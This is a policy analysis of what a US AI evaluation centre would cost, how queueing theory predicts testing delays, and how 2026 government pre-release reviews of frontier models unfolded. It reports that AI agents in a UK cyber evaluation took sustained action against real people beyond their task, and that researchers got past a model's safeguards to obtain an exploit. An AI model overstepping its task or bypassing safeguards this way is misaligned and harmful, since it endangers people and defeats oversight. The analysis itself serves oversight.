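In May 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank known as IFP, estimated what the centre would need to carry out its assignments. Its researchers interviewed people at leading evaluation organisations and compared their own figures with staffing at bodies such as UK AISI. They costed two versions:

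- A limited centre, at $26 million a year, would run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models, write baseline standards and follow the main risks. It would have little time for industry or foreign partners.
- An equipped centre, at $84 million a year, would carry out all the assignments and run more tests, more often.

IFP divided the equipped centre's work into four parts, which together cost $52 million: $24.6 million for building evaluations and standards, $13.7 million for monitoring AI progress and running evaluations, $10.2 million for sharing findings and working with industry, and $3.5 million for bringing expertise into government. The rest of the budget covers leadership and support staff, a 10% allowance for overheads, outside contracts (10% of the combined cost of personnel and overheads), and computing (8% of the same combined cost).

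In this model, each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including a salary of $195,200. Dividing the four sums by that figure gives about 70 people to build evaluations and standards, 39 to monitor and run them, 29 for outside work and 10 for expertise. Some of the 39 would follow foreign AI development, work with intelligence agencies or help set up a centre for sharing reports of AI-enabled attacks, rather than test models before release.

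The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research and policy organisation, proposed a centre of similar size. Using 2025 figures, its *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* budgeted for 80 to 150 technical staff and $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set the centre up, partly for secure computing. IFP lists no comparable setup cost, so its $84 million is better read as a running cost.

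UK AISI offers a rough check on both. Its current budget is close to IFP's figure for an equipped centre and funds more than 100 technical staff. The institute tested about one model a month on average.

### Is 8% enough for computing?

Under IFP's formula, the equipped centre would spend about $5.7 million a year on computing and the limited one about $1.8 million. Whether that is enough depends mainly on how a centre accesses the models.

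If testers use a model through its developer's own service, $5.7 million pays for a lot of testing. Split across 18 frontier models, it comes to about $317,000 each. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range cost about $2,000. At that price, a testing body could repeat the exercise more than 150 times for each model.

A thorough assessment could still use up the money. If it had 20 sets of tasks as demanding as Zero Energy, and each needed 100 runs, including failed setups and older models for comparison, it would cost $336,000 at $168 a run. That is slightly more than the share for one model. Many tasks are cheaper than Zero Energy, but tasks are getting longer.

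A government may need to run models on its own machines, because some tests require direct access to a model's weights and others use secret data that officials cannot send to a company. FAS suggested a cluster of 128 to 512 advanced AI chips for this work. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, running the cluster all year would cost about $3.4 million to $13.5 million, not including the cost of a building secure against foreign intelligence services.

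Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab is another sign that 8% may be low. According to HM Treasury, the lab will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. It will look for biological threats rather than test models, so these proportions can't be used to estimate a testing budget, but they show how expensive model use can become in scientific work. A testing body could also ask for free credits, though it would then depend more on the companies it tests.

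The table shows how IFP's totals change with a larger computing share and everything else the same.

| Computing as a share of personnel and overheads | Limited centre | Equipped centre |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (IFP's assumption) | $26 million | $84 million |
| 30% | $31 million | $100 million |
| 50% | $35 million | $114 million |
| 100% | $46 million | $150 million |

Even at 50%, people would cost much more than computing, so an error in the staffing assumptions could matter more. IFP's assumption that finished evaluations could run for many years before needing major updates already looks doubtful, because a model solved Zero Energy the first time UK AISI used it. IFP expected long-lasting evaluations to free the people who built them for other work, such as running tests. Some evaluations will last longer than Zero Energy, particularly those that check for a minimum level of danger. But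 if models keep solving the hardest ones this quickly, most of the 70 builders will have to keep building new ones.

The salary assumption is also low for the most important hires. IFP used $195,200 for everyone and acknowledged that this understates the pay of senior technical staff and overstates that of administrators. If the 39 people who monitor and run evaluations cost 50% more, the total cost would rise by almost $7 million.

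### What Congress and the White House have proposed

None of the main funding proposals for CAISSI had increased its budget by November 2026. In IFP's model, each employee costs about $456,000 a year, including overheads, contracts and computing, which gives a rough idea of what each proposal would pay for.

| Funding level | Amount per year | Approximate total staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 appropriation | $10 million | 22 |
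| 2026 appropriation plus loan | $15 million | 33 |
| House bill | $20 million | 44 |
| IFP's limited centre | $26 million | 57 |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million | 59 |
| IFP's equipped centre | $84 million | 184 |
| Draft Great American AI Act | $100 million | 219 |

The president requested $27 million, made up of an $11 million base and $16 million for expansion, including rapid testing of frontier models and evaluations of Chinese ones. That is $1 million more than the limited centre would cost, but if computing's share were 30%, the centre would cost more than the request. IFP noted that officials drew up the request before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, two models that greatly raised official concern about cyberattacks.

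The House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give the centre a permanent basis in law and $20 million a year. That matches a ceiling from the House Appropriations Committee, and a procedural rule prevents such a bill from offering more, Transformer explained. The money would not fund even the limited centre. The sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, proposed raising the amount to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying it was not yet possible to know exactly what the centre would need. He later told a hearing that it would really need closer to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop.

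The draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte wrote with Representative Lori Trahan, would authorise that amount, enough to cover the equipped centre even with a 30% computing share. But the draft would also give the centre more work, licensing and overseeing private auditors. The sponsors had not introduced it by July 2026, and disagreement over its limits on state AI laws had made it unlikely to pass in that Congress. Even if it passed, Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

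The administration could act sooner. IFP estimates that about 70% of NIST's $1.1 billion main research account is flexible, so moving 2% of the flexible part would provide about $15 million. Other agencies could pay the centre for evaluations or lend it staff. Most of these arrangements are temporary, and a specialist with a good private job may not leave it for a post that could end in a year.

### Limits that money does not quickly remove

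Pay is the most obvious obstacle. In December 2025, NIST advertised AI evaluation work at salaries between $120,579 and $195,200. A larger budget lets the centre hire more people, but it doesn't raise the maximum salary. NIST can use special appointments to pay some senior researchers more. FedScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested recruiting them for temporary tours of duty. Temporary appointments widen the pool of candidates, but people leave just as they have become experienced.

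Some posts have a much smaller pool of candidates. CAISI requires US citizenship and generally expects staff to work in person in Washington or San Francisco. A NIST advertisement for a cyber specialist also required a current TS/SCI clearance, which gives access to top-secret intelligence, so the centre could not hire a gifted hacker without one and wait for it to be granted. According to NIST, a post on the frontier assessment team had no such requirement, so clearances restrict some kinds of testing much more than others. Both notices used a fast-track hiring power meant for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates".

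The shortage also makes departing staff hard to replace. The centre's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead research at OpenAI on making language models do what people intend. If he left, the centre could not quickly hire someone with that experience, even with a bigger budget. People who know how to test biological or cyber risks are just as hard to find.

Secure computing takes time to build even when the money is available. FAS recommended a facility with no connection to outside networks and enough protection to withstand attacks by foreign states. Research it cited found that neither existing data centres nor AI companies' own systems were secure enough, so part of the design would be new. Under the FAS plan, construction would start 12 to 18 months after approval, and the enhanced centre would reach full capacity later. At their 2026 pace, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google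 would release almost 30 frontier models in 18 months. Energy Department laboratories could provide secure computing in the meantime if they had room for the work.

Political turnover makes all of this harder. Testers need months to learn the work, while officials can reverse an appointment in four days. New hires may also have to serve a one-year trial, after which they lose the job unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them advances the public interest. Two directors have left in four months, so candidates have good reason to wonder whether the job will last. A permanent legal basis would help more than a one-off payment, which is the best argument for the House bill despite its small budget.

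### The European Union and China

The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 and said it would employ more than 140 people. Only some of them would test models, because the office also has to apply the EU's AI Act, and the Commission planned to hire lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators as well as technical experts. If half the planned staff were technical, the office would have about 70 technical experts, fewer than UK AISI has.

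China reviews many more products before release than any of these bodies. Under rules from 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*). The regulator reported that 302 services had completed the process by the end of 2024, including 238 that year, or about 20 a month. UK AISI averages one model a month.

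The Chinese system can handle this volume partly because providers do much of the testing. Under a technical standard from February 2024, they assess their own services or hire an outside organisation to do it. Provincial offices of the regulator then check the application and can put their own questions to the service before the national office decides. The provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and when human reviewers check a sample of the answers, at least 90% must be acceptable.

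Most of those questions concern what a service says. The standard covers politically forbidden content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. Carvao describes the system as closely tied to information control and state supervision. A chatbot can answer all 2,000 questions acceptably and still be able to break into a computer network. Many of the 302 filings may also have needed little new work, since several services can use the same underlying model. Chinese agencies may test for dangerous capabilities separately, but the number of filings is not evidence that they do.

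## When does a queue form, and how fast does it grow?

A team can have enough time to finish a year's tests and still keep models waiting for weeks. Models arrive at irregular intervals and some tests take much longer than others, so the team has too much to do in some months and too little in others. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can be used to estimate how long the waits will be.

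### Arrival rate, test length and utilisation

A testing team's utilisation is the share of its available time that incoming work takes up. It equals the arrival rate, which is the number of models that reach the team in a given period, multiplied by the average length of a test. If 12 models arrive in a year and each occupies the team for three weeks, the team has 36 weeks of work in a 52-week year, so its utilisation is 69%.

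Utilisation is ρ = λS, where λ is the arrival rate and S is the average test length. With several teams, ρ is λS divided by the number of teams.

If utilisation stays above 100%, the backlog keeps growing. Twenty models a year would bring one team 60 weeks of work, so the team would fall another eight weeks behind each year. Below 100%, the average queue eventually stabilises, but it can still be long.

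*Non-Parametric Models of a Service System*, a set of lecture notes from Technion, an Israeli university, gives a rule for calculating how long each new model waits. The wait equals the previous model's wait plus the length of that model's test, minus the time between the two arrivals. If the result is negative, the new model doesn't wait.

Suppose a model reaches an idle team and its test takes five weeks. If the next model arrives two weeks later, it waits three weeks. If it arrives eight weeks later, it doesn't wait, and the team has had three idle weeks. Those idle weeks don't shorten the wait of a model that arrives in a busy month, so models can queue even when the team has enough time over the year to test them all.

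### Little's law and Kingman's approximation

Little's law connects the size of a backlog with the time that models spend in it:

L = λW

Here L is the average number of models in the backlog, including any the team is testing, and W is the average time from a model's arrival to the end of its test. If a testing body receives 12 models a year and has an average of six in its backlog, each model spends an average of half a year there. An outsider could estimate this delay from the arrival rate and the average backlog if the testing body published them.

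Little (1961), in *A Proof for the Queuing Formula*, proved the law with very few assumptions. It holds for any number of teams, any order of testing and any mix of short and long tests. But it requires a stable long-run pattern, so it doesn't apply to a backlog that is still growing.

Little's law can't predict the wait from the workload alone. Kingman's approximation, which builds on work that the mathematician John Kingman published in 1961, does that for a single team:

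Wq ≈ S × ρ/(1 − ρ) × (Ca² + Cs²)/2

The average wait before a test starts, Wq, is the average test length multiplied by a utilisation factor and a variability factor. The utilisation factor is ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of time the team is busy. It is 1 when the team is busy 50% of the time, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. *On Queues in Heavy Traffic* (Kingman, 1962) studies utilisation just below 100%, where waits become roughly proportional to 1/(1 − ρ), so halving the team's remaining spare time roughly doubles the waits.

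Ca measures how much the gaps between arrivals vary, and Cs measures how much test lengths vary. Each is a standard deviation divided by an average. If models arrived at regular intervals and every test took the same time, both would be zero and no model would wait. If arrivals are completely random, Ca is 1. According to Technion, the formula is exact for one team with random arrivals. For other arrival patterns it gives an upper limit, which becomes more accurate as utilisation approaches 100%.

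### An example with one team

The following figures are illustrative and do not describe CAISSI or UK AISI. One team tests one model at a time, in order of arrival, and works 52 weeks a year. Tests take three weeks on average. Arrivals are random, and test lengths vary enough that Cs is 1, so the variability factor is also 1.

| Models a year | Utilisation | Average wait before testing | Average wait plus testing | Average backlog |
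|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | 1.2 weeks | 4.2 weeks | 0.4 models |
| 9 | 52% | 3.2 weeks | 6.2 weeks | 1.1 models |
| 12 | 69% | 6.75 weeks | 9.75 weeks | 2.25 models |
| 15 | 87% | 19 weeks | 22 weeks | 6.4 models |
| 17 | 98% | 153 weeks | 156 weeks | 51 models |

In theory, the team can test just over 17 models a year. At 12 models a year, the average wait is already more than twice as long as a test. Increasing the number by a quarter, to 15, almost triples the wait, even though the team still has seven spare weeks a year. Holidays would make the wait longer, because with 46 working weeks the team could test only about 15 models a year.

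Suppose the wait and the test together must fit into 30 days, the length of the US review window in 2026. To average 30 days, the team can take only about five models a year, which leaves it idle about 70% of the time. More than a third of models would still take longer, because 30 days is only the average. Test lengths vary so much that about a quarter of tests would take more than 30 days even if they started immediately.

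Adding a second team cuts the average wait by far more than half. If 15 models arrive a year and the two teams share one queue, the wait falls from 19 weeks to about 0.7. Each team is busy only 43% of the time, and a model waits only if it arrives while both are busy, which happens about a quarter of the time. If each team instead had its own queue, perhaps because each dealt with different developers, the average wait would be 2.3 weeks.

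Two teams sharing a queue could test about 19 models a year with an average of 30 days from arrival to result. That is close to the rate at which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released frontier models in 2026. The example leaves out retests, research, foreign models and all of a testing body's other work, so it doesn't show that two teams are enough.

### What makes the waits longer

Developers often release models close together. ITPro reported that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all launched on 22 September 2026. If three models reached an idle team on the same day and each test took exactly three weeks, the last model would wait six weeks, and its results would be ready after nine. In the one-team example, if the year's 12 models arrived in six pairs, with random gaps between the pairs, the average wait would rise from 6.75 weeks to 11.6 weeks, even though the team would have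 the same amount of work.

Retests lengthen the queue by adding work. Suppose half of the 12 models need an extra week of testing after the developer fixes a problem. The average test grows from 3 weeks to 3.5, and the average wait more than doubles, to 14.7 weeks. If every model needs the extra week, the team has 48 weeks of work a year and the average wait rises to 48 weeks. A testing body that finds many faults and checks every repair can therefore have a much longer queue than a less careful one.

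Extra teams may not help if every test needs the same specialist. Suppose two teams receive 20 models a year, and one biologist must spend two weeks on each. A model would wait about 1.5 weeks for a free team. But the biologist would have 40 weeks of work a year, and the wait for the biologist, treated as a separate queue, would be about 6.7 weeks. A third team would not shorten that wait. Nor would extra teams shorten the wait for a secure computer cluster or a connection to the model that only one group can use at a time.

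Testing the riskiest models first shortens their wait but lengthens it for the others. Suppose five of the 15 models in the one-team example go to the front of the queue, but the team always finishes the test it has started. The five wait 3.6 weeks on average and the other ten wait 27, so the overall average is still 19 weeks. The testers also have to decide which models are riskiest before they have tested them properly, and a risky model they underrate may wait half a year.

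Testing can also stop while models keep arriving. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the limits of their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and assigned several teams to improve security. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most evaluation activity in the last week of September, after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing how it designs its tests. Anthropic and OpenAI had released several models that month, including Claude Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

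The institute paused only part of its work, and it has not said how much testing it had to postpone. In the one-team example, if the team had no backlog and then stopped completely for six weeks, it would need about 13 weeks to catch up if 12 models arrived each year. With 15 models a year, it would need about 39 weeks because it would have so little spare time.

### When the release date is fixed

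The example so far assumes that developers hold each model until it has been tested. Voluntary agreements don't require this, so a shortage of testing capacity may never appear as a delay.

Some models might get no test. Suppose the single team accepts a model only if the team is free when the model arrives, and developers release the others untested. With 15 models a year, the team would test about eight and miss about seven. No models would wait, and the team would be busy less than half the time, so someone who looked only at the backlog and workload might conclude that the team had staff to spare.

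The other possibility is shorter tests. If every developer allowed one week and the team tested each model for one week, it could report 15 completed tests out of 15 without delaying any release. It would have done 15 weeks of testing instead of the 45 needed for full tests, and a count of completed tests would not show the 30-week shortfall.

Real testing windows can be shorter than a week. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, an AI-assisted list of figures from developers' documents. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, gave no formal assessment of the same model because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. Neither case shows that the testers had too few staff. Some work takes longer than three days however many people a team has. But outsiders would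 see the same result if the team were overloaded, because in both cases the model comes out on time and nobody reports a backlog.

*Operations Systems with Discretionary Task Completion* (Hopp, Iravani and Yuen, 2007) provides a theory for this kind of work, in which the people doing a task judge when it is finished. Most organisations handle an uneven workload with spare capacity, stocks of finished goods or waiting time. The paper adds a fourth way, which is to vary the quality of the work. A testing body can build its tools in advance, but it can't stockpile finished tests of models it hasn't received. If the release date leaves no time to wait and the budget doesn't cover spare staff, the quality of the tests has to fall in busy periods.

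Average waiting times can hide the problem too. Little pointed out that L = λW fails if λ includes arrivals that never join the queue. One can exclude those arrivals or count their waits as zero. If developers release models untested, either choice would make the testing body look better, because those models would be left out of the average or would lower it. A better measure is the share of qualifying models that received the full planned test before release. To calculate it, outsiders would need to know which tests were planned and which were dropped, as well as how many were completed.

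### Where the model breaks down

The averages in the example describe the very long run, but a testing body sees only a dozen or two models a year. If the team starts with no backlog and receives 15 models a year, the first 15 wait about five weeks on average, and the fifteenth waits about eight. The average wait approaches 19 weeks only after many years, by which time the number of models, the tests and the team will all have changed. Short waits in the first year are therefore weak evidence that a team has enough capacity. In practice, one very long test or a few launches in the same fortnight could matter more than the long-run average.

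Developers also don't choose their dates at random. They know roughly when a model will be ready and could book a testing slot months ahead. If the 15 models arrived at perfectly even intervals, the long-run average wait would fall by about half. But rival developers have commercial reasons to launch at the same time, and a model that finishes training late may miss its slot and arrive when another developer's model is due.

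Real testing bodies can work on several models at once, which the one-team example doesn't allow. This helps if people would otherwise be idle, for example while a long automated test runs, but it doesn't create more staff time. Two three-week tests done one after the other finish after three weeks and six weeks, but if the same people divide their time equally between them, both finish after six. Switching between tasks also takes time. *Load Effect on Service Times* (Delasay, Ingolfsson and colleagues, 2018) describes a study of a recruiting firm in which a little multitasking increased the number of vacancies filled, while too much made each vacancy take longer to fill.

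The assumption that test lengths stay the same is probably the weakest. Most queueing models assume that a job takes the same time however long the queue is, but the research that Delasay and colleagues reviewed contradicts this. In one bank, staff spent less time on each order when they were busy, which the researchers attributed to skipping steps such as follow-up paperwork. Several hospital studies linked crowded wards to earlier discharges, although others found no such effect. People can also slow down, because long periods of heavy work cause fatigue and they need time to remember where they were when they return to an interrupted task.

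Kingman's approximation will overstate the wait if testers cut their tests short under pressure, and it won't measure how much less thorough those tests are. It will understate the wait if testers tire. The benefit of a second team is also uncertain, because testers can choose how long to spend on each test. Hopp and colleagues found that when workers have this choice, sharing a queue helps less and adding capacity can even increase congestion. Testers with more time may use it to investigate results they would otherwise have left alone. The tests would then be better, but the queue would shrink by less than the formula predicts.

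## What happened when the US government reviewed models before release in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government forced two Anthropic models off the market and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. By early autumn it had a voluntary review procedure, and both OpenAI and Google had taken part. These cases are the closest so far to a real trial of government review, and they involve several causes of delay unrelated to how long a test takes.

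### Claude Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities to distribute more widely. By early June, about 200 firms had access to it through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's invitation-only programme for cyber defence, as Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

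Anthropic was therefore choosing who could use a model that mattered to national security. Federal officials wanted such models for their own defenders and had to decide what to do about the next one. They started from a bad position because the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after contract talks broke down over the limits the company wanted on military use.

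According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company worked on a new approach from about late April with the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies. At least five parts of the government were involved before any order set out who should do what.

### Executive Order 14409

The White House planned to sign an AI executive order in late May and had already invited AI executives, but abruptly postponed the signing, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Officials had argued for weeks about how restrictive and how mandatory the testing programme should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. President Trump signed a nearly identical version of the order on 2 June.

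Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up two things. The first was a classified benchmarking process to measure the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide, after consulting other officials, which level of ability made a model a "covered frontier model". The second was a voluntary framework under which developers could:

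- ask the government whether a model still in development was covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose those partners, who would use the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

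The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, before its public release. If a developer then spends three weeks with those partners, the public could get the model more than seven weeks after the government first got access. The order also sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered and no minimum period of access, so a developer could give the government three days and still be taking part.

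The definition covers only cyber abilities, so being able to help someone make a biological weapon would not make a model qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed to other possible gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

The order does not mention CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work on models and consult the Commerce Department through NIST. Agencies have to carry out the order with existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources they would have for technical work such as the benchmarking. CAISI had to fund any extra testing from its 2026 budget of about $15 million.

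Section 3 of the order ends with a clause that it must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The clause limits only what Section 3 authorises. Another part of the order preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber defenders. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

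At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive. It barred foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Quartz reported about 90 minutes' notice, while Anthropic wrote that the directive took effect immediately.

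The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers little they could not already get from other public models. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published its own analysis.

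Anthropic did not object to the government having power over releases, but it wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical grounds. It warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop every developer from releasing anything. There was no agreement on how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government should act.

The government restored access in two stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to "certain trusted partners" that the government had approved, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day, after 19 days offline.

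Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that detects dangerous requests. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong, so it is unclear how much the fix influenced the decision. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear which changes satisfied the Commerce Department, particularly on access by foreign nationals.

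CAISI seems to have had little influence on either the recall or the return. It had apparently tested the model days before the shutdown, and its director was reportedly briefed on the model's technical abilities, but Transformer attributed the outcome to a struggle among people close to the president. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

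### GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch, including in meetings at the White House in early June. The company expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve individual customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. Axios described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A person familiar with the request told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to Mythos's. On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

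OpenAI's own tests put GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three versions, below the company's "Critical" level of cyber ability. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working exploit on its own.

The limited preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI sent names to the government and received feedback on them. The restriction also covered the two cheaper versions, Terra and Luna.

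CAISI then did more testing. OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared a broad launch. OpenAI announced the date that night and released all three versions to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

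OpenAI complied but wrote that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from businesses, developers and the people defending computer networks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT-5.6 as US seeks early access* reported that Altman accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

### Was the review voluntary?

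After news of the clearance, a White House official disputed that the administration had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models. The official cited the clause on licensing in the June order.

A week earlier, Lutnick had written that his office worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The two statements do not strictly conflict, because Anthropic was under a legal order and needed the government to lift it, while OpenAI had received only a request and described its cooperation as voluntary.

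But OpenAI probably could not refuse that request in practice, even though it was legally free to. Less than two weeks before the request, the Commerce Department had shut down a competitor's best models with almost no warning, and OpenAI had good reason to fear the same treatment if it refused. The person who described Lutnick's meeting with Altman also spoke of agencies approving the model, which is hard to reconcile with the official's account.

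Critics thought the government had created a licensing system without admitting it. Roytburg and Nolan reported that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called it an "informal" regime with no consistent rules. Other critics warned that companies would have no published criteria to meet and no way to appeal. The law firm Ropes & Gray suggested in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that companies could gradually come to treat review windows and trusted-partner lists as requirements.

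### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August, close to its 1 August deadline. An official confirmed this on 3 August and said the White House would discuss the framework with companies the next day, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the framework. The administration had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

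By then the secrecy had led to a lawsuit against federal agencies (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The advocacy group Protect Democracy was among the framework's critics.

The government has good reasons to keep the cyber benchmark classified. Publishing it could help developers train models to score below the threshold, and it could reveal which attacks worry the government most. Those reasons don't apply to the procedure, which officials could explain without revealing any test questions. They could publish when the 30 days begin, who signs off and what happens if a test is unfinished on the last day. Without that information, a developer outside the talks can't plan a launch around the review, and outsiders can't tell whether a delay is due to unfinished testing or a pending decision.

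### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

GPT-6 Astra went through the new process before its launch on 3 September. Altman told Axios that the review was voluntary, "but we of course did it", and called it productive. OpenAI released the model first to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, and paying customers were due to get access within days.

Astra, by contrast, had been late because OpenAI itself slowed the release to add safety testing in response to the model's cyber abilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the protections the company added, including stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and a check of its behaviour before staff could use it. The overview does not mention the government review.

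OpenAI planned to move Astra from restricted to wide access in days, compared with almost two weeks for GPT-5.6, even though it rated Astra as the more dangerous model. Having a framework in place may explain part of the difference. But OpenAI had also strengthened its safeguards, and the government may have had Astra for longer before the launch, so the comparison doesn't show that the new process was faster.

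Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and initially gave it only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. It was also voluntarily giving the US government early access, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet* reported that wider release would follow testing with US agencies and trusted partners, and that Google had set no date for it.

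The June order puts government access before release to trusted partners, but for Argon the two seem to have overlapped. Google described the government process as still under way when the cyber defenders already had the model, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*. An overlap like this shortens the wait for the public, but it also lets outsiders use the model before the government has finished testing it. Google gave these defenders a version without its cyber safeguards, so it was relying on having chosen them well.

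### How much of the delay was testing?

The public accounts give several causes for these delays, but a shortage of testers is not among them. They rarely include how much time each cause added.

| Model | Restriction on access | Government testing | Other known causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Offline from 12 June to 1 July | CAISI tested old and new safeguards | Export controls, a new classifier, disputes among officials |
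| Claude Mythos 5 | Offline until 26 June, then approved US organisations only | Not reported separately | Export controls, customer approval |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies at first, public from 9 July | Further CAISI tests during the preview | Missing rules, customer approval, OpenAI's own tests |
| GPT-6 Astra | Restricted programme first, from 3 September | Review before launch | OpenAI's extra safety work |
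| Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted cyber defenders first, from 30 September | Early access for the government | Google's staged release |

The lack of rules clearly affected the release of GPT-5.6, and a larger testing team would not have fixed that. OpenAI described the limited preview as a stopgap until the government had a repeatable process, and the agencies still had five weeks to design one.

Customer approval affected how many people could use the model in those 13 days. Approving customers takes officials' time, but not necessarily testers' time. The work was manageable with 20 companies, and OpenAI planned to add more within a week. Checking thousands of business customers one at a time would create a separate queue, even if every test finished early.

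Disputes among officials probably did the most to prolong the Fable case. The government had tested the safeguards before launch, and Anthropic says the later tests showed that even the old ones were very strong. But those 19 days also include the time needed to train and check the new classifier, and neither side has said when that work was finished, so it is impossible to say how many days the disputes added.

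The time spent on testing is hardest to isolate for GPT-5.6. CAISI's additional tests took less than two weeks, since they fell between the start of the preview on 26 June and the clearance on 7 July. But OpenAI had already planned two more weeks of testing by human attackers before the public launch, according to Roytburg and Nolan. Two weeks from 26 June is 10 July, a day after the actual release, so the government's tests may have added nothing to the wait. Alternatively, OpenAI may have scheduled its own tests to fill a delay that the government had already imposed.

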